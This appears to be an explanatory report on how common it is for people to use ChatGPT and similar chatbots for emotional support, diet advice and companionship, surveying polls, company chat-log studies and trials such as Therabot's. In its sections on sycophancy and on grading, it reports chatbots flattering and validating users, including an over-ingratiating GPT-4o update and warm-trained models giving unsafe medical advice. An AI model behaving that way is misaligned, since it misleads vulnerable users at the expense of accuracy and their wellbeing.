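# General-purpose chatbots used as therapists, dietitians and companions: how common it is and what harm has been documented

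## What it means to use a general-purpose chatbot as a therapist, dietitian or companion

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI product for any task, from drafting emails to explaining tax rules. ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic) are among the best known. None is a health service, but many people bring them problems they might otherwise take to a therapist, a dietitian or a friend. The American Psychological Association, in its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), counted emotional support among the most common uses of these products that year and warned that their makers did not create them to deliver mental health care.

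People use a chatbot as a therapist when they seek relief from distress or help with a mental health problem. For example, a student who can't sleep before exams might describe the panic and ask how to stop it. People use a chatbot as a dietitian when they ask for advice on eating that fits their own body or illness. A man just diagnosed with high blood pressure might ask for a week of low-salt dinners. People use a chatbot as a companion when they talk to it for the sake of conversation, as a widow might when she tells it about her day each evening because the house is quiet.

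These uses can overlap. A request for a meal plan can turn into a conversation about shame and eating without the user deciding to seek therapy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that people sometimes unintentionally form relationships with chatbots they started using for work.

Other products are designed for these roles. Therapy chatbots, such as Dartmouth College's Therabot, are meant to deliver psychological treatment, while companion apps, such as Replika, offer friendship or romance with an artificial character. Results for one type do not necessarily apply to another, because the developer of a therapy chatbot can keep the conversation to a particular method, while ChatGPT responds to whatever the user types.

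Regulators also treat the types differently, according to what the seller claims. An undated presentation from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, explains that if a maker claims its chatbot can diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder, it must show that the chatbot is safe and effective before the FDA will clear it. The presenter knew of no AI chatbot that had been cleared this way, so a purpose-built chatbot was not necessarily an approved one. Some chatbots are also hard to classify. Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, resembles Replika more than ChatGPT, but the American Psychological Association groups it with ChatGPT, so some of the association's warnings about general-purpose chatbots may be based on a rather different product.

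### How chatbots produce answers, and why the answers change

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that continues a conversation by predicting the next word or part of a word. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers build one. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The model can then continue almost any text, including a conversation between a worried person and a kind adviser. Next, the developer trains it further on people's ratings of its answers, rewarding the kind they prefer. Neither stage resembles clinical training, and a model that predicts text well can still produce false statements.

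Some of the ratings come from ordinary users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company uses clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to shape the model's behaviour.

The finished product includes more than the model. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window and web access, and a company may add filters that block harmful text. Many chatbots also save details from earlier chats and supply them to the model later, so a user who mentioned a divorce in March may get a reply that refers to it in June. This memory is convenient, but the American Psychological Association wants developers to limit it because it can create the illusion of a continuous relationship.

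A company can change its chatbot overnight. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (OpenAI, *Expanding on sycophancy*). The updated model was so ingratiating that OpenAI withdrew the update within days (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It had removed the model once before, but brought it back after some paying users asked for more time with it (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-5.1 was removed on 11 March 2026 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), and by 29 September OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026).

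Model changes are a constant problem for anyone reading the research. An article about GPT-4o describes a model that ChatGPT users can no longer choose, and a model's name may not identify the version researchers tested. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions that were both called GPT-5. On the company's own set of difficult mental health conversations, the 15 August 2025 version scored 0.273 out of 1 and the 3 October version scored 0.926.

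### Sycophancy and emotional dependence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Training on people's ratings can encourage it, since people often like agreement. It does little damage when someone asks for a recipe, but it matters more when a user is convinced that everyone at work is plotting against them, or that they need to lose weight when they don't. The American Psychological Association contrasts this with therapists, who are trained to know when to support a patient and when to challenge one.

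Emotional dependence is attachment to a chatbot that causes distress when the chatbot is unavailable, or that crowds out other relationships and obligations. OpenAI has a related category, "emotional reliance", and its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the worrying pattern as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The American Psychological Association lists preferring the chatbot to people, hiding one's use of it and spending excessive time on it as warning signs. Being fond of a chatbot or using it daily does not by itself meet the definition.

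### What a clinician has that a chatbot lacks

A clinician has a licence and can lose it. The American Psychological Association points out that licensed mental health providers in the United States answer to state boards, follow a professional code of ethics and must report potential harm to the patient or to others. Most must also keep up their training.

The clinician can also examine the patient. A therapist can hear a flat voice, notice that someone has stopped washing, and ask about things the patient did not mention. A dietitian can weigh the patient and check blood results and medicines before suggesting a change of diet. A chatbot has only what the user supplies, mostly text or speech. If the user leaves out a history of anorexia or a kidney disease, the chatbot will probably give advice suited to a healthy person.

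A more obvious difference is follow-up. A clinician books another appointment and can call if the patient misses it, but a conversation with a chatbot ordinarily ends when the user stops typing.

Clinicians must keep what patients tell them confidential, with exceptions such as serious danger. Chatbot companies keep records of what users say under their own privacy policies, and the American Psychological Association warns of breaches and commercial profiling. A patient harmed by a clinician's negligent treatment can sue under well-established rules, but courts are still working out who is liable for a chatbot's advice.

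A chatbot used as a companion should be compared with a friend, who has none of these duties. Friends have needs of their own, get bored, disagree, and may notice that someone has grown thin or stopped going out. The association calls relationships with AI systems one-sided, even when the user feels otherwise.

### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

People confided in chatbots even when the programs were very crude. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that searched each typed sentence for a keyword and rearranged the sentence by a fixed rule. For example, a rule of this kind turns "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days", regardless of what the words after "I am" mean. Joseph Weizenbaum gave the program the manner of a psychotherapist because a program in that role can get by with no knowledge of the world.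 If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, and so supplies the sense of being understood. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*, users told the program about their troubles and stayed attached to it after Weizenbaum had explained how it worked. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. He spent much of his later career arguing against such trust in machines. Purpose-built products such as Woebot, which offered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, arrived in the 2010s, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users by late February 2026, as CTV News reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*.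 In September the company gave a figure of 1.2 billion for its products together, of which ChatGPT is the main one, so a problem that affected one in a thousand users would affect over a million people.

### Four kinds of evidence

Surveys collect people's own accounts of what they do and how they feel about it. They can estimate how common a use is if the sample resembles the population and the question is clear. A question about "emotional support" is unclear because the term could mean anything from getting help with severe depression to complaining about a flatmate. A survey of current users also misses everyone who tried a chatbot and gave up. Surveys are observational studies, meaning that researchers record what people do without assigning it, so they can't show cause by themselves. If heavy users are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have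 used it more because they were already lonely. Bengio and colleagues cite studies suggesting that existing vulnerabilities drive heavier use, which gives the second explanation some support.

In a scripted test, researchers send a chatbot prepared messages, often as an invented user, and grade the replies. This is the quickest way to find out whether a chatbot can give a dangerous answer, and researchers can repeat the same messages after an update or on a rival product. These tests don't measure how often real users get such answers. OpenAI deliberately fills its tests with cases that are likely to go wrong, and cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

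The grading is also less reliable than it looks when given as a percentage. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether replies were desirable or undesirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Two graders choosing at random would agree about half the time. A good score also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models that researchers had trained to sound warm became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, while scoring about as well as other models on standard tests.

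In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to conditions by chance, so they can attribute differences in outcome to those conditions but not to anything participants chose for themselves. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT every day. Researchers randomly assigned some participants to voice and others to text, and voice made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average, but they had largely chosen how much to use it, so the study, like a survey, can't show that heavier use caused those outcomes.

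Trials also provide little evidence about rare events. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that around 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be fewer than one person in a given week among 981 typical users. Researchers have also run most trials on products other than general-purpose chatbots. The studies that the American Psychological Association cites for the benefits of mental health chatbots do not include general-purpose ones.

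The last kind of evidence comes from chat logs, medical case reports and court filings. Chat logs cover more real conversations than anyone could read, so companies rely on software to detect problems, and it is less reliable when the problem is rare. Suppose that 500 of a million users are in a crisis, and that the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would flag 450 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, making the company's estimate nearly three times too high. Software that misses more cases and raises fewer false alarms could just as easily make the estimate too low. Logs also do not contain a diagnosis or show what the user did after the conversation, and outside researchers seldom get access to them.

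Case reports and court filings supply some of what the logs lack, often in detail. They can establish what a chatbot wrote to a particular person and the order of events. But these cases come to light because something went badly wrong, so they don't show how many people had similar conversations without being harmed. A plaintiff's filing also presents only one side's account.

### Three views of the practice

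People who stress access to care argue that chatbots help many people whom health services do not reach, and that taking the chatbots away would leave them with nothing. Many clinicians and their professional bodies answer that a general-purpose chatbot should not do a clinician's work, because it cannot assess a patient and nobody takes professional responsibility for its output. Critics of the industry blame the design, arguing that companies have built products that flatter users and hold their attention, and could build them differently.

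People disagree partly about what to compare chatbots with. Using a chatbot with a given error rate may look beneficial compared with getting no help at all, but reckless compared with seeing a competent therapist. The rest of the disagreement depends on questions that evidence can at least partly answer: how chatbots reply to people who are suicidal, delusional or in distress; how safe their dietary advice is, especially for people who are ill or prone to eating disorders; whether their company relieves loneliness or creates dependence; whether using them causes psychiatric crises or only coincides with them; and who is legally responsible when a user is harmed.

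## How many people rely on chatbots in these ways, and why

About one American adult in ten uses a chatbot for emotional support, one in five for diet and fitness information, and one in twenty-five for companionship, according to a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center. Other researchers have reported figures from 10% to 54% for mental health alone, mostly because they asked different people or counted different things. All of these surveys are American, and the results may not apply to countries where seeing a clinician costs less.

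### What adults report

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, in which 49% said they used chatbots. Pew then asked those users whether they ever used chatbots for particular purposes. Of the users, 20% said they did for emotional support or advice, 8% for companionship, and 40% for diet and fitness information. These groups make up 10%, 4% and 20% of all adults, so "one in five" and "one in ten" can both be accurate figures for emotional support, depending on whether they refer to chatbot users or all adults.

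Use for emotional support drops with age, from one in five adults under 30 to about one in ten of those aged 30 to 49, and is lower still among older adults. Women are slightly more likely than men to use chatbots this way, but there is no such difference for companionship. Pew did not ask how often people did any of these things, so someone who once asked how to get over an argument with a colleague counts the same as someone who confides in ChatGPT every night.

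KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. In the past year, 16% had used an AI tool or chatbot for information or advice about their mental health or emotional wellbeing, including 28% of those aged 18 to 29 and 8% of those aged 50 and over. Of all adults, 11% had used one to look up symptoms or general information, 11% to seek advice or coping skills, 10% to compare treatments, and 9% to talk through personal concerns as they might with a companion. The 16% overstates how many people use a chatbot as a therapist, because it includes uses such as looking up the symptoms of depression, which is closer to using a search engine than to seeing a therapist.

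### Teenagers and young adults

The most detailed figures on young people come from RAND, a research organisation. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. In it, 19.2% said they had ever turned to a chatbot for mental health advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which is about 8.2 million people if the sample is representative. The share was 24.1% among those aged 18 to 21 and 25.0% among females.

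Of those who had asked for such advice, fewer than half (42.8%) did so at least monthly, or about 8% of everyone surveyed. About 3% of everyone surveyed did so at least weekly, and about 1% daily or almost daily.

Among those who had asked, 91.7% found the advice somewhat (66.7%) or very (25.0%) helpful. McBain and colleagues caution that a high rating may reflect the chatbot's flattery rather than the quality of its advice. They also found that 63.3% of users had told nobody they were using a chatbot this way, while 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

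*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reported a figure of 13.1% from an earlier survey. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the change as a rise of more than 40% in a year, but the first survey ran in February and March 2025, only about nine months before the second. The first survey also asked about feeling "sad, angry, or nervous", and the second added "stressed", so a student who had only asked for help with exam stress might have answered no the first time and yes the second.

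Regular use hardly changed. The share of all respondents who sought advice at least monthly was 8.6% in the first survey (65.5% of users) and 8.2% in the second. The growth was therefore among people who had tried it once or hardly ever did it, although the samples are too small to rule out a modest rise in regular use as well. Most of the growth was among under-18s. The share of 12-to-17-year-olds who had ever asked for such advice rose from roughly 8% to roughly 16% (calculated from the totals and the figures for 18-to-21-year-olds), while the share of 18-to-21-year-olds rose only from 22.2% to 24.1%. The first survey included just 147 people in the older group, so its figure for them is imprecise.

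Pew Research Center got a similar result for teenagers. In September and October 2025, 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 16% said they had used them for casual conversation.

Young adults don't necessarily think using chatbots for loneliness or stress is good for people. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults conducted in June 2026. Among those under 30, 49% thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness, and 23% thought they did more to help. On stress, adults under 50 were about evenly split.

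### Why the figures differ

One survey seems to contradict all the others. In October 2025, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues asked 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49 on how many days in a typical week they used "GenAI tools or chatbots to discuss or deal with your mental health concerns", and 35% said at least one (*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, 2026). The table compares this result with those of the other surveys, including one published as an online table by West Health-Gallup, a partnership between a health nonprofit and the polling company Gallup.

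| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew), February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Ever uses a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 10%; about 20% of under-30s |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | 1,343 adults | Used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year | 16%; 28% of under-30s |
| West Health-Gallup, undated | Adults | Used AI for information or advice on mental or emotional concerns in the past 30 days | 10% |
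| McBain and colleagues (RAND), November 2025 | 1,009 people aged 12–21 | Ever asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2%; 24.1% of those aged 18–21 |
| Ueda and colleagues, October 2025 | 1,805 adults aged 18–49 | Uses AI for mental health concerns at least one day in a typical week | 35% |

Age explains most of the difference between Pew's 10% and RAND's 19.2%. Pew's sample includes pensioners, most of whom never use chatbots, while nobody in RAND's was over 21. Among Pew's under-30s the share is about 20%, not far from RAND's 24.1% for 18-to-21-year-olds.

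The difference between Pew and KFF probably has more to do with wording. Someone who had only looked up the symptoms of panic disorder would probably say no to Pew, which asked about "emotional support or advice", but would say yes to KFF, which asked about "information or advice". The shares of KFF respondents who sought advice or coping skills (11%) or talked through their concerns (9%) are each within a percentage point of Pew's 10%.

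The time period matters too. RAND's figure would fall from 19.2% to about 8% if it counted only people who ask at least monthly. The share of people who have *ever* done something also tends to grow each year, even if those who tried it once never do it again.

None of this explains the 35% weekly use that Ueda and colleagues found. People who use AI for mental health every week should be a subset of those who have used it in the past year, yet KFF's past-year figures are lower, at 28% for ages 18 to 29 and 18% for ages 30 to 49. The likely reason is that Ueda and colleagues recruited from a commercial online panel, whose members sign up to take surveys, and told them the subject was seeking help for mental health. About 70% of participants had seen a mental health professional at some point, and 34% had moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety. Ueda and colleagues say that the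 sample is not nationally representative. The survey is more useful for comparing participants with each other. Heavy users made up 5.5% of the sample, and participants who had had thoughts of suicide in the past year had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, after adjustment for other characteristics. The survey can't show whether the suicidal thoughts or the heavy use came first.

The highest figure comes from a George Mason University survey described in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. In the survey, 54% of respondents had used AI to manage "stress, anxiety or mental health needs", and 15% did so daily. This wording is broad, so the figure could include someone who asked a chatbot to organise a busy week.

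The nationally representative surveys suggest that about one in ten adults, and between a fifth and a quarter of young adults, use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Considerably fewer probably do so regularly.

### What psychologists see in their patients

Surveys of clinicians measure how many of them see this use among their patients. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* describes an April 2026 survey of 1,242 licensed psychologists. It found that 35% of them had patients who used AI as an additional mental health professional, 39% had talked with patients who had used AI to diagnose themselves, 22% had patients who used chatbots for friendship, and 13% had patients who used them for intimate relationships.

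The 35% is a share of psychologists, not of patients. If every psychologist had 30 patients and knew about every case, 35% of psychologists would have at least one patient who used AI this way even if only about 1.4% of patients did. The true share of patients could be much higher, because many may not mention it, but it can't be determined from this survey. The completion rate was also only 6.3%, and psychologists with strong feelings about chatbots may have been more likely to reply.

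### Diet and nutrition

More people ask chatbots about food and fitness than about their feelings. In Pew's February survey, 20% of adults said they ever do the first and 10% the second. West Health-Gallup found that 24% had used an AI tool or chatbot for nutrition or exercise in the past 30 days, and 10% for mental or emotional concerns. Gallup's 24% may be higher than Pew's 20%, despite covering only one month, because Gallup asked about any AI tool, which would include the AI summaries at the top of search results, while Pew asked only about chatbots.

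The Gallup figures also contain an apparent inconsistency. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report that only 25% of more than 5,500 adults surveyed between October and December 2025 had ever used AI for health information or advice. Of those who had done so in the past 30 days, 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise. Even if all of the 25% were recent users, only about 15% of adults would have asked about these topics, well short of 24%.

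The numbers do fit if about 40% of adults had asked about at least one health topic in the past month. The figures for other topics, such as physical symptoms and medication side effects, imply the same 40%. Gallup also estimated that 14% of recent users, or 14 million people, had skipped seeing a health care provider because of what AI told them. That would mean about 100 million recent users, which is also about 40% of adults. Perhaps many people who ask about protein or calories don't think of this as health care until they see "nutrition or exercise" on a list. If so, surveys that ask only about "health" will miss many of the people who use a chatbot as a dietitian.

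Neither Pew nor Gallup separated diet from exercise. They also did not separate healthy people who want dinner ideas from people with diabetes, kidney disease or an eating disorder, for whom a bad answer is much more dangerous. The 20% and 24% are therefore best read as upper limits on how many people use chatbots for the kind of advice dietitians give.

### What the companies' chat logs show

Emotional use looks rare in the companies' own studies. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used software to sort a sample of messages from adults' personal accounts by topic. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for another 0.4%. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care together made up 5.7%. In Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), people sought emotional support, personal advice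 or company in 2.9% of conversations. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5%.

These results are compatible with the surveys, because the companies counted messages or conversations and the pollsters counted people. In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent about 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. At that rate, 100 users would send about 2,600 messages a week, and 1.9% of those, or about 49, would be personal. Ten users sending five personal messages each would account for all of them. So 10% of users could be confiding in ChatGPT every week while 98% of its messages were about something else. Across all users, 1.9% came to about 340 million messages a week.

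The share of messages that are emotional can also fall while the number of people sending them rises. If programmers start sending twice as many messages about code, emotional messages become a smaller part of the total, even though people are confiding as much as before.

OpenAI's 1.9% also depends on how the software sorted thousands of ambiguous messages. A request for help wording a text to an estranged sister, for example, could reasonably go under writing or relationships. Anthropic counted whole conversations, so a three-hour exchange about a divorce carried the same weight as a single question about a spreadsheet. Claude's users may also be unusual, since 6% of adults in Pew's survey used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Both studies describe 2025, when ChatGPT had far fewer users than it does now.

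Neither percentage is a good guide to how many people rely on a chatbot. To measure that, a company would need to publish the share of its *users* who have such conversations and how often they have them. OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis count people, but they cover only the most serious cases.

### Why people ask a chatbot

Speed is the most common reason people give for using chatbots this way. Of the adults who had used AI for physical or mental health in the past year, 65% told KFF that wanting quick information or support was a major reason. Marie Bragg, a psychologist at NYU Langone Health, told Scientific American that her younger patients like being able to ask a question in the middle of the night.

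Cost is harder to interpret because pollsters asked about it in different ways. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 34% of adults used chatbots for health, and about two-thirds of them (22% of all adults) did so partly because chatbots are free or cheap. But only 19% of KFF's AI health users said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider. Gallup asked about both unwillingness and inability to pay. According to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), 27% of recent users said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they were unable to. So for most people, the low price seems to be an attraction rather than the only way they can get help.

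Poorer people more often use chatbots out of necessity. In Gallup's survey, 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

Lack of a provider follows a similar pattern, as a major reason for 18% of KFF's AI health users but 38% of those under 30. Raynes and Maese found that 16% of recent users had turned to AI because they could not get access to a provider, and 21% because a provider had dismissed or ignored them. The second group had already reached a provider, so more appointments alone might not bring them back to providers.

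These answers all cover health in general, and people may have different reasons for asking about anxiety than for asking about a rash. KFF's figures on insurance suggest that they do. Among uninsured adults, 30% had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults, but the two groups were equally likely to have used it for physical health. This pattern is consistent with people using chatbots in place of therapy they could not afford, but age could also explain it, because uninsured adults are younger on average.

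But some people who use chatbots for mental health also get professional care. In RAND's survey, young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot (27.7%, against 19.2% overall). They may simply have had more problems to ask about, but they did have access to care. Of the adults who had used AI for mental health, 42% told KFF they had later followed up with a mental health professional. Ueda and colleagues found that, among chatbot users in their sample who had ever seen a professional, 28% had been going less often since they started using AI. Some may have stopped because they felt better or had finished treatment.

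Privacy is both a reason to use chatbots and a reason to avoid them. Some people use them to keep health questions private from other people, such as a parent or a doctor. In KFF's survey, 36% of AI health users said that feeling more comfortable looking things up privately was a major reason, and 18% of all adults told Pew that they used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. Most young users in RAND's survey had told nobody about their use, which fits with this. But people also worry about privacy from the companies that run chatbots. KFF found that 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, and 54% of people who don't use chatbots told Pew that worry about their personal information was a major reason. Even among people who had given an AI tool their test results, doctor's notes or other medical information,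 65% were concerned about the privacy of that information.

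## The view that chatbots help people whom health services do not reach

The argument for access starts from a shortage of clinicians. Nicholas Jacobson, whose laboratory at Dartmouth College developed Therabot, says that the United States has on average 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), he says that nothing replaces in-person care, but that software could support the large number of people who do not receive it. On this view, someone who types to ChatGPT at two in the morning would usually have no other help, and the chatbot is free and answers at once.

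The shortage of care is real but uneven. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get minimally adequate treatment, compared with 8% in low- and lower-middle-income countries. But the SmarterArticles blog post *The Unproven Cure* (2026) points out that England's public talking-therapy service, which advocates of AI often cite as an example of long waits, starts treatment a median of 21 days after referral. The case for chatbots is therefore strongest in poor countries, although most of the evidence about them comes from rich ones.

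### What users say they gain

Many people also find a chatbot easier to confide in. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed 5,370 Reddit posts and their comments for the reasons people gave for using chatbots this way. One user saw a therapist only every month or two and turned to AI when they needed to vent between sessions. Another didn't want to burden friends but felt worse for keeping quiet, so they talked to ChatGPT or Character.AI. Others used a chatbot to put feelings into words or to practise talking to people without being judged.

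Some of the same users also described habits they couldn't control, and one warned against letting an algorithm become a "yes man". Another found comfort in crying to an AI character until it switched to generic crisis messages, which felt impersonal and made things worse.

These accounts explain why people value the conversations, but they can't show how many benefit. Four of the eleven forums were about companion apps or artificial characters, and many of the most emotional posts were about Character.AI, so the accounts are only partly evidence about general-purpose chatbots.

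Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, asked similar questions of 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About 75% said the conversations were often or very often helpful or relieving, and 3% said they were harmful or destabilising that often.

Their answers complicate the access argument, because 71% were already in therapy, taking psychiatric medication, or both. Their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62%). Fewer said they couldn't afford professional help (31%) or couldn't get it soon enough (29%). One in five was afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant feared being admitted to hospital, because nobody else could look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease.

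The survey's sample will contain few of the people whom health services have never reached. People could qualify by having symptoms of, or treatment for, a condition that a professional had diagnosed, and 95% had been diagnosed with something at some point. The survey therefore doesn't show that most chatbot users have a therapist. But it suggests a broader version of the access argument, which is that a patient can have a therapist and still have nobody to tell when it matters, or have things they will not tell anyone, a problem that training more therapists would do little to solve.

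### The Therabot trial

In March 2025, Michael Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published the best-known trial of a generative chatbot for mental health. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, the researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and sorted them into three groups: major depression, generalised anxiety, and high risk of an eating disorder. Within each group, they randomly assigned people to the chatbot, Therabot, or to a waiting list.

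According to Dartmouth, the 106 people assigned to Therabot had four weeks of unlimited use with regular prompts, then four more weeks in which they could start conversations themselves. They used it for about six hours in total. After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among those with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19% in the group at risk of eating disorders. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment, so many of them resembled the people health services do not reach.

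The percentages describe change within the Therabot group. They overstate Therabot's effect, because people tend to join a trial when they feel bad and some would have improved anyway. Effect sizes are a better guide because they measure the difference between groups relative to how widely scores vary. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* reports effect sizes from 0.627 to 0.903, which is a substantial benefit, since 0.5 is conventionally considered medium and 0.8 large.

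The trial did not assign anyone to a therapist, so Jacobson's claim that the results are comparable to outpatient cognitive therapy relies on other studies of other patients. The Therabot group also got daily attention and a reason to expect improvement, and people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing. The difference between the groups includes the effects of these conditions as well as any effect of the therapy.

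Comparing a treatment with a waiting list is a poor way to find out why it works, but supporters of access make a good point that the comparison is close to the right one if the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no care. Someone who feels better because a program asked about their day has still benefited.

A more serious problem is that ChatGPT is a different product from Therabot, used in different conditions. According to Jacobson in *Can AI Chatbots Help With Mental Health Treatment?* (Tomasi, 2025), more than 100 people had spent over 100,000 hours developing Therabot. They trained it on dialogue based on established therapy methods, and it offered a button to call a crisis line when it detected suicidal ideation. Staff checked the conversations and were ready to step in. ChatGPT users have no such staff oversight and may use it for years rather than weeks. The trial shows that a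 language model can deliver helpful treatment under supervision, but it provides little evidence about whether a general-purpose chatbot does so unsupervised. Heinz himself said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

The evidence for other chatbots built for therapy is weaker. SmarterArticles describes a March 2026 meta-analysis by Jun-Seok Sohn and colleagues that pooled the results of 39 randomised trials. The chatbots had small effects on depression (0.31) and anxiety (0.28), and 35 of the trials had a high risk of bias. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, another meta-analysis, found a benefit for depression (0.40) but none for anxiety.

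Companies making the access argument have sometimes relied on weaker study designs. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, tested a chatbot from the company Slingshot AI on 299 adults with at least moderate symptoms. Average depression scores fell by 0.93 on the same kind of scale, more than in the Therabot trial. But the study had no control group, and the researchers classed 57% of participants as following a non-responding course.

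### Trials of ChatGPT itself

Kuta and colleagues ran the trial most relevant to this argument. Between November 2024 and early 2025, they randomly assigned 147 English-speaking adults to three groups for three weeks. One group had nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, using GPT-4o until they reached their message limit and a lighter version after that. The second used ChatMind, a chatbot built for therapy, and the third received no intervention.

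The ChatGPT group improved by about 2.5 points more than the untreated group on a 27-point depression questionnaire, an effect size of 0.44. This is encouraging for supporters of access, particularly as Kuta and colleagues found no significant difference between ChatGPT and the purpose-built chatbot. But 2.5 points is less than the roughly 3.3 that clinicians commonly treat as the smallest worthwhile change, and about a quarter of the difference came from the untreated group getting slightly worse. ChatGPT showed no significant benefit on a second depression measure, anxiety or well-being.

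The trial was also small, and more than a third of participants did not complete the final survey. It found no difference between the two chatbots, but it had too few participants to show that they work equally well. The comparison of ChatGPT with no treatment was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of outcomes they tested, which makes a chance result more likely. They also excluded anyone being treated for a psychiatric condition.

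A much larger trial gave a less favourable result. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o (the May 2024 version). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but their well-being had improved no more than the control group's, and immediately after the conversation it had been slightly lower.

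This result doesn't show that chatting is useless, because the control group also talked to a chatbot. Both conversations may have helped equally, or neither may have. Luettgau and colleagues also recruited a general sample rather than people in distress, who would have had more room to improve, and one short session is a weak test of something people do every week. The trial does count against the idea that the chatbot's advice makes people feel better. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being than those who didn't, but this was also true when the advice was about hobbies.

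Both trials used the since-withdrawn GPT-4o, and a newer model might do better or worse.

### Where the 16% figure comes from

Critics of the access argument often cite the statistic that only 16% of chatbot interventions based on large language models have been rigorously tested for clinical efficacy. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), a preprint by Suhas BN and colleagues, gives the figure in this form. SmarterArticles traced it to a 2025 review in *World Psychiatry* by Yining Hua and colleagues, which examined 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024.

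Hua and colleagues sorted the studies by what they tested: whether the chatbot worked technically, whether people would use it, or whether it reduced symptoms. Of the studies of chatbots based on large language models, 77% tested whether the chatbot worked technically and 16% tested whether it reduced symptoms. Across all types of chatbot, including older ones that followed fixed rules, 47% of studies tested whether the chatbot reduced symptoms.

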